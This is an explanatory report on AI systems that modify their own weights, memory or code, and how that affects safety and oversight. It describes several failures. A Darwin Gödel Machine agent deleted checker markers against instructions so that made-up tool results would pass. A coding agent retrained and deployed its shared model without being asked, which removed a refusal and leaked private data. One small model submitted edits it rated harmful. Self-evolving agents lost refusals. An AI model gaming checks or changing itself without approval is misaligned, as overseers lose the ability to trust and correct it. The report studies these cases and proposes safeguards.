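*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific weakness in safety training, which had mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's replies. If a reply began with "I cannot", the rest usually followed as a refusal, but if it began by agreeing, the model often continued with harmful content. Fine-tuning also changed those opening tokens the most. The researchers therefore added a penalty during fine-tuning that kept the opening of each reply close to the original model's and left the rest freer to change.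 In tests on Llama 2 and Gemma models, this preserved most refusals, and the models learned ordinary tasks nearly as well as they did without the penalty.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it did not mention to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The flawed code was much the same in both cases, so the difference came from the apparent deception. The first set of training data was not harmless, but an automatic filter for violent or abusive text would probably have accepted it.

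These results show that a maker should test refusals again after any further training, even on data that looks innocent. They don't give a failure rate for the leading assistants of late 2026, which have newer safety training and usually also separate filters. The 2026 experiments on personalisation and fact learning described above don't provide one either, because they tested facts, tasks and general skills rather than refusals. Paula and colleagues found large changes in Gemma's predictions after only 1,500 training examples, but it is unknown whether the model also became more likely to answer dangerous requests.

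### Short sequences and small models

Most of the experiments that changed weights used models with 0.8 to 14 billion weights, far fewer than the trillion or so in the open model behind Cursor's Composer. Shenfeld and colleagues say earlier research suggests that larger models resist forgetting better, but they don't know whether the link between forgetting and KL divergence holds for the largest models. The comparison of eight methods used only Qwen3-8B, and the methods could rank differently with a larger model or one that reasons at length before answering.

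The experiments also set a harder problem, in some ways, than a company would face. Paula and colleagues used no replay, and O'Neill and colleagues trained on each fact alone. A company that retrains on its own servers can mix in old examples, combine thousands of new facts in one batch and discard a bad checkpoint. The high rates of forgetting in these tests are therefore a better guide to what might happen if a phone trained on each of its owner's messages in turn than to what happens in an ordinary scheduled update.

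In other respects the tests were too easy. The researchers usually decided where one task ended and the next began, and most supplied correct answers for each. Everyday conversations have no such boundaries or answers. The sequences were also short: three tasks for the laptop-sized models, three months of Wikipedia changes and twenty invented facts. Lin and colleagues used the longest sequence, a thousand facts, but tested a model with only 1.3 billion weights. At one release every five hours, Cursor's loop would make twenty updates in about four days. No experiment here followed a model as large as Cursor's through even twenty updates.

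## Experiments: models built to change their own weights

In the experiments on forgetting, researchers chose what a model should learn and how to train it. A few research systems leave some of these choices to the model. People still set the goal in every case and usually wrote the program that selects which changes to keep, although the systems' names suggest machines that improve themselves without help.

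### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Training a model on a passage of text can teach it very little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, questions about short factual passages without showing it the text. The model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before training on the passages and 33.5 per cent afterwards.

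SEAL first has the model write a list of a passage's implications, called a self-edit. If the passage gives 1890 as a bridge's opening date, the model might write that nobody could have crossed it in 1880. A program written by the researchers then trains an adapter on the passage and the self-edit together, which raised the score to 39.7 per cent.

An outer loop teaches the model to write more useful self-edits, the lists it is trained on. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits. The program trains a separate copy of the model on each one, tests the copy on questions about the passage and keeps the self-edit with the best score. It then discards the copies and trains the original model to imitate the 50 self-edits it kept. After two rounds, the self-edits had become more detailed, and training on them gave a score of 47.0 per cent.

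Lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 46.3 per cent, 0.7 points below SEAL. That gap is about seven of the 974 test questions, so it is safer to call this a tie. SEAL had a clearer lead when a single training run covered 200 passages, scoring 43.8 per cent against 39.4 for GPT-4.1's lists. In that test, the model's own lists from before the outer loop scored 41.0, so the loop added 2.8 points.

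In a second test, a model with a billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, including the learning rate and whether to add rotated or flipped examples. After the outer loop, 72.5 per cent of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20 per cent before. The test was small (eight puzzles with five attempts each), and the researchers had picked puzzles that a hand-tuned recipe could always solve, so good settings were known to exist.

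When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. The reward counted only questions about the current passage, so nothing in the outer loop discouraged forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for forgetting in future versions. *STABLE* (2025) builds on their published code in further work on continual learning.

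SEAL would be hard to use on a phone. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate on data-centre hardware. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and a phone owner's messages don't come with any.

### A model that edits its weights with code

SEAL changes weights by gradient descent, like ordinary training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, published in November 2026, a model writes new values into its weights with Python code. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. Many of its answers to competition mathematics problems reached the limit of 16,384 tokens before it had finished, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The researchers asked it to improve at these problems by fixing this weakness.

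Each session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. At every turn the model writes a brief explanation and takes one action. It can run code that reads or replaces weights, up to 200 times. It can also make up to 20 requests in total to view its hidden states (the intermediate numbers a network computes for each token) or to have practice problems answered with the old weights, the new weights or both. A session takes a few hours on one graphics processor.

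The Python environment has no internet access. It turns off gradients and blocks code that computes them or runs an optimiser (a program that adjusts weights to reduce a loss). It also blocks changes to the network's input and output tables, and changes that multiply a whole table of weights by one number, because these could act like a simple change of settings.

One of the tools supplied by the researchers weakens part of what a table of weights, W, contributes to the hidden states:

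W ← W − αuuᵀW

Here u is a direction in the hidden states and α is the fraction of the output's component along u to remove. If a table's output is (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.05, the output becomes (2.85, 4). In an early session, the model set u to the difference between the average hidden states of 20 finished answers and 20 unfinished ones, then removed 5 per cent of the component along u from the outputs of two tables in one layer. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

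To find out whether an edit helps, the software runs a paired test. The old and new weights answer the same problems, starting from the same random numbers, so differences in difficulty cancel out. For problem i, let dᵢ be the share of answers the new weights get right minus the share the old weights get right. With m problems, the estimated gain and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) are:

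gain = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m) / m

standard error = √[Σ(dᵢ − gain)² / (m(m − 1))]

Suppose the differences on four problems are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. The average gain is 0.25, or 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14 points. Even a gain this large could easily be luck. Most of the model's tests were small enough to carry this risk, so in later sessions the researchers set aside 300 problems that the model could neither read nor use. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested the edit once on 256 of these problems and reported the result. The model then chose whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

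The researchers reported the first eight sessions under these rules. They measured the submitted edits on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each.

| Session | The model's edit | Gain on the reserved problems (points) | Decision | Gain on the 490 unseen problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | Submit | 0.5 (could be chance) |
| 2 | Changed one direction in the last layer | 6.6 | Submit | 4.0 |
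| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | No test | Withdraw | No test |
| 5 | Changed a decay setting in 1 layer | 0.2 | Withdraw | No test |
| 6 | Changed a decay setting in 9 layers | 0.2 | Withdraw | No test |
| 8 | Raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | Submit | 6.6 |

The best edit, from session 8, raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, a gain far too large to be chance. The edit makes part of the network lose earlier text faster, and the model's explanation was that long reasoning would then get stuck less often.

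### What the edits improved

Most of the gain, and perhaps all of it, came from the model finishing more answers. The share that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent. Accuracy on finished answers was 86.1 per cent with the original weights (57.2 / 66.4) and 86.3 per cent after the edit (63.8 / 73.9). For session 2, it was also 86.1 per cent. When it finished, the edited model was about as likely to be right as the original. Finishing more often is useful to anyone waiting for an answer, but it isn't evidence that the model had become better at mathematics. A higher token limit would presumably have let the original model finish some of the same answers, though it would have used more computing.

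The 490 problems tested only mathematics, so the results don't show what else the edit changed. For example, a user would want to know whether the model still refused dangerous requests, since other kinds of further training can weaken refusals.

Fan and colleagues write that over eight sessions the accuracy of the model in use "only rises", but this depends on the order of the sessions. Each session started from the original weights, and each newly submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of adding to it. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent. The experiment shows three separate attempts that happened to come in ascending order of accuracy, rather than a model building on its own improvements.

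The copy of the model that wrote the code also kept the original weights in every session, and its edits changed only the copy being tested. A bad edit therefore couldn't damage the model's ability to notice the mistake. This protection would be weaker if a later session started from an edited model.

The reserved test was a useful but rough check on the edits. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on it, but one turned out to be nearly useless and the other was the best of the eight. The reserved test allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, a quarter of the final limit, which may explain part of the mismatch.

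The 9-billion-weight version of a smaller model ran no such test. It added random noise to its weights and tried the results only on problems it already got wrong, so a loss of accuracy could not show up. It rated its changes as harmful or ineffective but submitted them anyway, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5 per cent to zero. The 4-billion-weight version also broke its test copy but withdrew the edits at the end, and the 2-billion-weight version never managed to make an edit.

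The researchers conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The evidence is fairly thin, because they report only one full session per smaller model on its own weights. Even the 27-billion-weight model withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the others. It improved itself only in later sessions with a lower limit, which made tests quicker and let it run more of them.

### Repairing a damaged copy

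In another experiment, the researchers copied the 27-billion-weight model and overwrote eight rows of one table in the copy with random noise. The copy's accuracy on 200 problems fell from 58.5 per cent to zero. They told the undamaged model that some values in the copy were corrupt, but not which ones.

After several failed attempts, the model compared the largest weight in each table with the median. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged table and at most 163 times in the others it checked. The model then wrote a rule that capped extreme weights in the damaged table and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0 per cent. Capping the damaged table alone would have given 55.0 per cent, so the other 19 changes lowered accuracy. The repair also raised average accuracy on six sets of image questions from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, although the model had not tested it on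 images. The original scored 84.3 per cent.

In these early sessions, nothing stopped the model from reading the clean weights on the computer's disk, but the researchers checked the code from every repair session and found that none had done so. So the model did locate the fault and fix most of it itself. The fault was easy to spot, though, because the researchers had to use extreme values to break the model at all. Noise less than a third as strong had barely affected accuracy. A company with a clean copy would restore that copy rather than repair the damaged one, and the hash checks that protect model files on phones could detect far smaller damage.

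People authorised all of this self-modification. They chose the weakness to fix, the tools and the limits, and the model decided only which edit to submit. Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every model that another model produces before anyone uses it.

### Learning inside a released file

In-Cell Learning, which Liu and colleagues describe in a technical report dated 1 September 2026, keeps a model's released file unchanged while the model learns. It relies on the rounding that makers use to compress models. A 4-bit file has only 16 possible codes for each weight, and each group of weights shares a scale. Suppose the available values near one weight are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Anything between 0.25 and 0.35 is stored as 0.3, so the running model can use 0.32 for that weight, which still rounds to the code in the released file.

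The method trains a correction that cannot leave this interval, or cell:

w = w_released + M tanh(z)

Training adjusts z, and tanh(z) always lies between −1 and 1. M is slightly less than the distance to the edge of the cell. In the example, with M close to 0.05 and z at 0.5, the weight becomes about 0.323. The corrections go into a separate file, and removing it restores the original model.

The researchers used this to teach published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma between 83 and 99 per cent of a set of real facts. Learning several batches in sequence was harder. In two runs with an 8-billion-weight model, replaying old examples kept every earlier batch at 92.8 per cent or more of its original score. But the score on a newly taught batch fell from 76 to 38 per cent over one run and from 82 to 45 per cent over the other, because the cells were filling up. Rounding the updated weights into a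 new file makes room again. The researchers call this a major version because the file is different. Over a full cycle of updates, scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three general tests and by 13.7 points on a fourth.

Liu and colleagues argue that the main drawback of learning in deployment is the loss of certification, not the computing required. This is plausible for a hospital device that needs an outside review, but much less so for Cursor's coding model, which the company tested automatically every few hours. The method gives an auditor a fixed starting version and a clean way to restore it, but the updated model still needs its own validation.

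In the paper, an ordinary training program updates the model's weights using material that people supply, although the full title describes language models that "update their own weights". The researchers mention a model directing its own updates only as a future possibility.

### Weights that change while a model reads

Some networks are designed to change certain weights every time they process text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber built systems in which one network learned slowly by gradient descent and set the "fast weights" of another. The fast weights store information from the most recent input, while the slow weights keep what the system learned in training.

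Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a modern version from Google Research. A Titans model has a part that looks closely at recent text, a set of fixed weights for general knowledge of the task, and a memory module whose weights change as it reads. The module learns to associate one piece of information with another. Its basic update is a gradient step:

M ← M − η∇ℓ

M stands for the memory's weights, and ℓ is its error in recalling the new association. A large gradient means the text was surprising. For example, if the memory is a single weight that should store the value 2, the error could be (M − 2)². Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.25, the weight moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Each repetition is less surprising and changes the memory less. Titans also carries some of the surprise over to the words that follow, and lets old memories decay to make room for new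 ones.

This is a form of test-time training, which is training that happens while a model is in use. The changes normally don't last. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related memory design, uses the term "test time memorization" instead because what the model learns typically doesn't carry over to a new, independent text once the memory has been cleared. If Margaret told such an assistant her nickname, the name might stay in the memory's weights until the conversation ended and then disappear. In practice this is closer to stored context than to retraining. A product could save each user's memory and reload it later, which would make the memory more like a Face ID template.

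Titans could handle texts of more than 2 million tokens, according to its developers. Others had trouble checking such results. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, December 2025), a paper by Google researchers, takes the idea further. It compares current language models to a person who can't form new long-term memories: they know what they learned in training and the text in front of them, with nothing in between. The researchers' model, Hope, fills this gap with several memories that update at different rates. The fast ones adapt quickly but soon lose what they learn, while the slow ones keep it for longer. Hope also learns part of its own update rule, so the text it reads can affect how strongly it learns from the text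 that follows. The researchers call their designs proofs of concept.

Letting a network influence its own step size is risky. In the single-weight example, a step size of 1.5 would move the memory from 0 to 6, then to −6, doubling its distance from the correct value of 2 each time. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying part of Hope to images, reports that unrestricted updates were unstable in that setting and adds a control on the step size.

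Some openly released models already use a milder form of fast weights. Many layers of Qwen3.5, the family used in the self-rewriting experiments, keep a table of associations that they update with every token. The table is specific to the text being processed, and the weights in the model's file stay the same.

### Rewriting the code around a frozen model

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the software that uses a model's weights, but not the weights themselves. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a modern AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

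The system starts with one simple coding agent, built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent examines logs of its own failed tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. A separate program tests the new version and, if that version can still edit code, adds it to an archive. The program then picks another agent from the archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants, and repeats the process. Weak agents stay in the archive because a later improvement may build on them. The agents can't change the rules for choosing among them.

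After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, up from 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full test rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent had scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to select it during the search, but some of that apparent progress was probably luck, so the full-test score is a better guide.

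The changes included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt. They also helped when the agent used other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

One smaller experiment produced a clear case of cheating. When its input became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out the results of a software tool it had never run. To get the system to fix this, the researchers added special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, and a hidden checker looked for places where the model had imitated the markers in its text. After two rounds of changes, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checker then had nothing to find, even though the model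 was still making up tool results.

Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code. Hiding the code didn't prevent it entirely, because the checker still depended on markers that the agents could remove. The reserved problems in the self-rewriting experiment were better protected, because the model had no access to them in the later sessions.

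### Whether any of this runs in consumer products

None of these papers reports a consumer product that uses its system. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and state that they did not deploy them in real software development.

| System | What changes | Who set the goal | What ran the loop | What decided which changes to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | An adapter | Researchers, with questions about each passage | The researchers' program; the model wrote the training data | The program, by test score |
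| Self-rewriting | Weights in a copy of the model | Researchers | The researchers' program; the model wrote the edits and chose its tests | The model, after seeing the reserved test |
| In-Cell Learning | Small corrections to the base weights | Researchers, who chose the material | An ordinary training program | Researchers |
| Titans and Hope | Memory weights | Researchers, when they trained the model | An update rule built into the network | The same rule, with no separate check |
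| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Researchers, through coding tests | A fixed search program; the agents wrote the changes | The program, if a new agent could still edit code |

Ren and colleagues write that self-improving agents are moving from prototypes to deployed systems, but their definition includes agents that change only their prompts, notes or tools. They describe such changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, which helps explain why products use them first.

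## Experiments: agents that changed a model without being told to

In September 2026, Irregular reported that a coding agent with an ordinary repair job had retrained the model it ran on and put the result into use. Nobody had asked it to change the model, whereas people authorised the other systems that rewrite their own weights or code. The case is the closest evidence so far of autonomous self-modification, though how close depends on the experiment's set-up.

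### One model, two jobs

Irregular studied a self-hosted system, which an organisation runs itself instead of paying for access to another company's model. The system used an open-weights model, whose weights outsiders can download. One copy powered the coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. Both loaded from the same checkpoint.

The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up. For example, a request for a new column containing each rating minus 1.09 should produce:

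`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

The application started with a score of 0 per cent on a set of test queries, as one would expect with an invented language.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, testing tools, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It identified the model it shared with the application as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it and replaced it. The application and any new copies of the coding agent then ran on the retrained model.

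### When agents chose to retrain

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when Irregular gave them a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular's summary shows that an agent can go through with such a change, but it gives no completion rate for any model and no kelp score after the repair, so it doesn't show how often this happens or how well the repair works.

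Fine-tuning was a reasonable way to do the job. An engineer working with a model that has never seen kelp might either describe kelp's grammar in the prompt or train the model on examples. The agent was pursuing its assigned task, and the experiment provides no evidence that it wanted to change itself or escape anyone's control.

Irregular argues that training and deployment may each be legitimate but together can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. That seems right, and it makes this an unsupervised change. One could argue that Irregular authorised the change by giving the agent an open-ended instruction and access to everything it needed, but access to a release system does not normally mean approval of every release. The case is mild, however, because the agent broke no rule and bypassed no safeguard. A harder test would forbid changes to the model, or require a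 person's approval for deployment, and measure whether agents still went ahead.

Irregular evaluates the cybersecurity of models for leading AI companies, according to Seifi's *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026), so it has a commercial interest in problems that call for more testing. This makes a replication by another group, with full figures, more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the result.

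### Whether the agent modified itself

A running model normally uses a copy of its weights held in memory. Replacing the file on disk doesn't change that copy, so the agent that did the training probably finished its work with the old weights. Only instances started later would have loaded the new ones. This still counts as self-modification, which includes changes to the model a system will use next, but "the agent retrained a model it shared with the application" is a plainer description.

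Irregular's later agents inherited the change, so in one respect this went further than the experiment in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, where the copy that wrote the edits always kept its original weights. If the agent and the application had used separate checkpoint files, the same repair would have affected only the application, and nobody would have called it self-modification.

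There is less reason to call it self-improvement. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which an agent has to keep an update, use it in later coding work and do that work better than the old version under comparable conditions. Later agents did run on the retrained model, but the agent had trained it to write kelp, not to maintain software. Narrow training can damage unrelated abilities, so the later agents may have been worse programmers.

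### What else the training changed

In one demonstration by Irregular, the retrained model had learned private details during training and could repeat them without access to the records they came from. Suppose an agent builds its training examples from an application's logs, and one log contains a customer's phone number. After retraining, anyone who can send the model a request might be able to extract the number, even if they can't read the logs, and deleting the log wouldn't remove the number from the model.

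In another demonstration, retraining removed a learned refusal. Fine-tuning by people can do the same, but an engineer who starts a training run at least knows that the model needs retesting. Someone who asked only for correct kelp queries might not know that the model had changed. Because the checkpoint was shared, both side effects reached every service and coding agent that used it. These demonstrations show that such damage is possible, but they did not measure how common it would be.

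### When a model chooses its own training material

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to safety when people do authorise self-improvement but leave many of the details to the agent. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, they tested agents before and after the agents changed their weights, memory or workflow, and also examined the tools that agents made for themselves. They call self-improvement with unintended harmful results "misevolution".

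Three of the systems tested had changed their weights. In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains by solving them, while a Python program checks the answers. AgentGen trains a model on planning tasks that a language model generated. The third system, an agent that operates a computer, practises tasks chosen to address its recent failures.

Every Absolute-Zero and AgentGen model became less safe. The computer-use agent got worse in most categories of risk. In the researchers' examples, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before the training but did neither afterwards. Shao and colleagues then repeated the Absolute-Zero training on two 7-billion-weight models and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe replies fell gradually over 200 steps, so no single update was responsible.

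This happened even when the material the models had generated contained nothing openly harmful, so a filter on the training data would not have prevented it. The damage was also hard to repair. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe replies from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. Both percentages are consistent with a test of 400 requests, the size of one the researchers used. On a test of that size, the extra training would have added only 13 safe replies.

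Comparing models before and after self-training can't show that the models' control over the material caused the decline, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples chosen by people also weakens refusals. Training the same models on a similar amount of human-chosen material and comparing the declines would have been more informative. Some of the starting models were also base versions, which hadn't yet had the usual training to act as safe assistants, so the results are a poor guide to what a finished chatbot would lose.

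### Less safe with the same weights

The study's most striking numbers come from agents whose weights stayed fixed.

| What the agent changed or made | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals of 160 requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of the same 160 requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Tools | Unsafe handling of a later task, averaged over eight models | No earlier measurement | 65.5% |

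In the memory test, a coding agent built on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights worked on 50 software problems and saved the strategies it had learned. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 87 of the 160 malicious requests, down from 159 without them. The share of successful attacks rose only from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, because many of the requests it didn't refuse still didn't lead to a successful attack.

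Some of the decline in refusals may have come from the change in the prompt rather than from the notes. The earlier prompt described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. The later one also included instructions, given more than once, to use its past successes to complete the current task. A test with the same wording but irrelevant notes would have separated the two effects. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision brought refusals back up to 66.9 per cent.

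A second memory experiment simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds. The agent behaved stably until it gave an unreasonable customer a refund and received a high rating. It then began to favour refunds, and its safety score fell sharply at round 60. An assistant could plausibly pick up a bad habit this way, but the simulation may have encouraged it. One evaluation prompt that Shao and colleagues print for this experiment instructs the simulated customer to give high scores only to a seller who lies about a drone, so an agent that adapts to such ratings is learning what its evaluator rewards.

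The workflow result has a fairly simple explanation. A program searched for a better way to organise an agent's work on coding problems, and settled on making three independent attempts and then combining or choosing among them. The final step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, and a refusal contains no code at all. If each attempt has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, the chance that all three are refusals is:

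0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8 per cent, close to the measured 5.6. The match is partly luck, because real attempts at the same request are not fully independent. But the calculation illustrates how a system can become much less safe while the model inside it remains exactly as cautious.

In the tool tests, agents wrote a small program for one task and then faced a similar task with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Most handled the second task unsafely, either because the program was faulty or because they used it carelessly. This is a serious weakness, but the tests did not measure a decline, and the agents might have written equally poor code without any self-improvement.

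The memory result is probably the most relevant to someone choosing an assistant, because many products already store notes. Those notes are usually about the user rather than how to complete tasks, so they won't necessarily cause the same loss of refusals. Problems caused by memory are also easier to fix than those caused by changes to the weights. In the tests of bad habits learned from past ratings, none of the models behaved unsafely once the researchers removed the memory.

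### Permission to train and permission to deploy

Irregular recommends that organisations control both whether an agent may change a model and how they evaluate and approve the result. An organisation could do this with separate accounts. The agent's account can copy the weights, train the copy and save a new checkpoint in its own folder. Only a second account, which the agent can't use, can choose the checkpoint that the server loads, so users don't receive the retrained model until someone else releases it.

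Making the original weights read-only is also sensible, but it is not enough by itself. An agent could train a copy and edit the setting that specifies where the server finds its model, so that setting needs the same protection as the weights. An organisation that never wants its agents to train models can also withhold the training software. Clearly describing the preferred fix should make agents less likely to retrain the model.

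Evaluation has to be independent of the agent, which in Irregular's set-up had its own tools for testing the application. Even a perfect kelp score would not have shown whether the model leaked a phone number or failed to refuse a request. The tests therefore need to cover every service that shares the model, including the coding agent. To check for leaks, the organisation could put a fictitious account number in the logs beforehand and try to get the new model to repeat it.

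The person who approves a release also needs a record of the starting checkpoint, the training data and the test results. Shao and colleagues include similar measures in a checklist for self-improving agents, which calls for a log that nobody can alter, safety tests before a change goes live, a tested way to return to a safe version, and human review of any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety limits. They describe such measures as necessary but not sufficient.

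*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a research system with some of these controls. It improves the software around a coding agent without changing the base model. The system confines edits to a workspace, records each one in a versioned list and reverses those that don't work. Reversing failed edits would not necessarily remove one that made the agent both more capable and less safe. The paper describes the system as a controlled research prototype with incomplete protection against misuse.

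An organisation can separate permissions without having a person inspect every update. It could automate the tests and the release, provided the agent can't change either.

### Phones, hosted assistants and home computers

An agent on a locked phone would lack most of what Irregular's agent had. Apps can send requests to the phone's built-in model, but the model's files are protected, and a retrained copy would not carry the maker's signature. An app could train its own model within the limits of the phone's memory and battery, but it could not install the result as the phone's main assistant.

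Users of a hosted assistant are even further from the weights, which are on the maker's servers. If the assistant can run code, it normally does so in an isolated environment with no route to the system that releases models. But if a company gave one of its own coding agents access to the weights, the training software and the release system, it would recreate the conditions of Irregular's experiment, and customers could not tell.

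The closest home equivalent of Irregular's set-up is a personal computer whose owner runs an open model as a coding agent. The weights are often an ordinary file that any agent using the owner's account can overwrite. Training software is free, and deploying the retrained model may only require restarting a program. The owner can check whether the agent has replaced the file by comparing its hash with the publisher's, and can download the original again if the two differ.

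## Outside tests and incident reports: unannounced changes in products people use

Users of a hosted assistant have no model file to compare with the publisher's, so they can only check for changes by asking it questions and seeing whether its answers differ over time. Researchers have turned this method into a formal test, and companies have sometimes explained the changes that users noticed.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

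In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Some results got much better and others much worse.

| Task | GPT-4, March then June | GPT-3.5, March then June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime (accuracy) | 84.0%, then 51.1% | 49.6%, then 76.2% |
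| Questions that need several facts (exact answers) | 1.2%, then 37.8% | 22.8%, then 14.0% |
| US medical exam questions (accuracy) | 86.6%, then 82.1% | 54.3%, then 54.7% |
| Writing code (replies that ran as written) | 52%, then 10% | 22%, then 2% |
| Opinion survey (questions answered) | 97.6%, then 23.4% | 94.3%, then 96.7% |
| Sensitive or dangerous requests (answered directly) | 21%, then 5% | 2%, then 8% |

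In the first row's test, half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, but the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all 1,000 composite (not prime). Its accuracy on the primes fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, while its accuracy on the composites rose from 70.4 to 99.8 per cent. These details don't support the conclusion that GPT-4 had lost the ability to recognise prime numbers.

The first version of the paper tested only primes, so it showed GPT-4's sharp drop in accuracy on primes but not its improvement on composites. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed this out and added a test on 500 composite numbers with no small factors. On these harder numbers, all four models were mostly guessing. The March version of GPT-4 usually guessed "prime" and the June version usually guessed "composite".

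The coding score fell partly because the June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, so the full reply would not run even if the program inside it was correct. The blog post concludes that the models' behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of ability. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but the formatting change could still have broken developers' software that ran the replies directly.

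The June version no longer followed Chen and colleagues' instruction to think step by step, which looks like a real loss for users. The instruction had raised the March version's accuracy on primes by 24.4 percentage points, but it made almost no difference to the June version's accuracy. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions separately through its API, so the study compared two known releases and did not detect a secret change. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* attributes this kind of drift to companies' attempts to improve their models, which do not change unless people change them.

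### A test with 500 questions

Suppose a tester asks an assistant the same 500 questions in March and in June. It answers 400 correctly the first time and 380 the second. The score falls by 20 because 40 answers change from right to wrong and 20 change from wrong to right.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, ignores the 440 questions whose result stayed the same. If the assistant had not changed, each of the other 60 would have been equally likely to move in either direction. The test measures how far the split is from even:

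(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 ≈ 6.67

This split has a p-value of about 0.01, meaning an unchanged assistant would produce one at least as uneven about once in 100 tries. Asking the same questions both times makes the test much more sensitive. With two separate sets of 500 questions, scores of 80 and 76 per cent would give a p-value of about 0.13, which is weak evidence of any change.

The test also allows for randomness in a chatbot's answers, because random changes should go both ways about equally often. But it can miss a real change. If 30 answers improved and 30 got worse, the statistic would be zero, even if the maker had replaced the whole model. Someone who ran the test every day and counted any p-value below 0.01 as a change would also expect three or four false alarms a year from an assistant that never changed.

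Even a convincing result shows only that behaviour changed, not why. The cause could be new weights or a change to the system prompt, a filter or the serving software, which runs the model and delivers its replies. In a consumer app, the assistant might also have remembered the tester's earlier questions. This is one reason to test through an API, where the tester controls more of the input, but the results may not apply to the app.

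### Watching hosted models for silent changes

Many companies host open models, such as Llama and Qwen, for developers who choose a model by name and expect it to stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a cheap way to check. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. Every hour, the researchers sent a prompt consisting of the letter "x", asked for a single token in reply and recorded these logarithms. They then compared each token's average over 24 requests with its average over the next 24:

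S = average over all tokens of |new average − old average|

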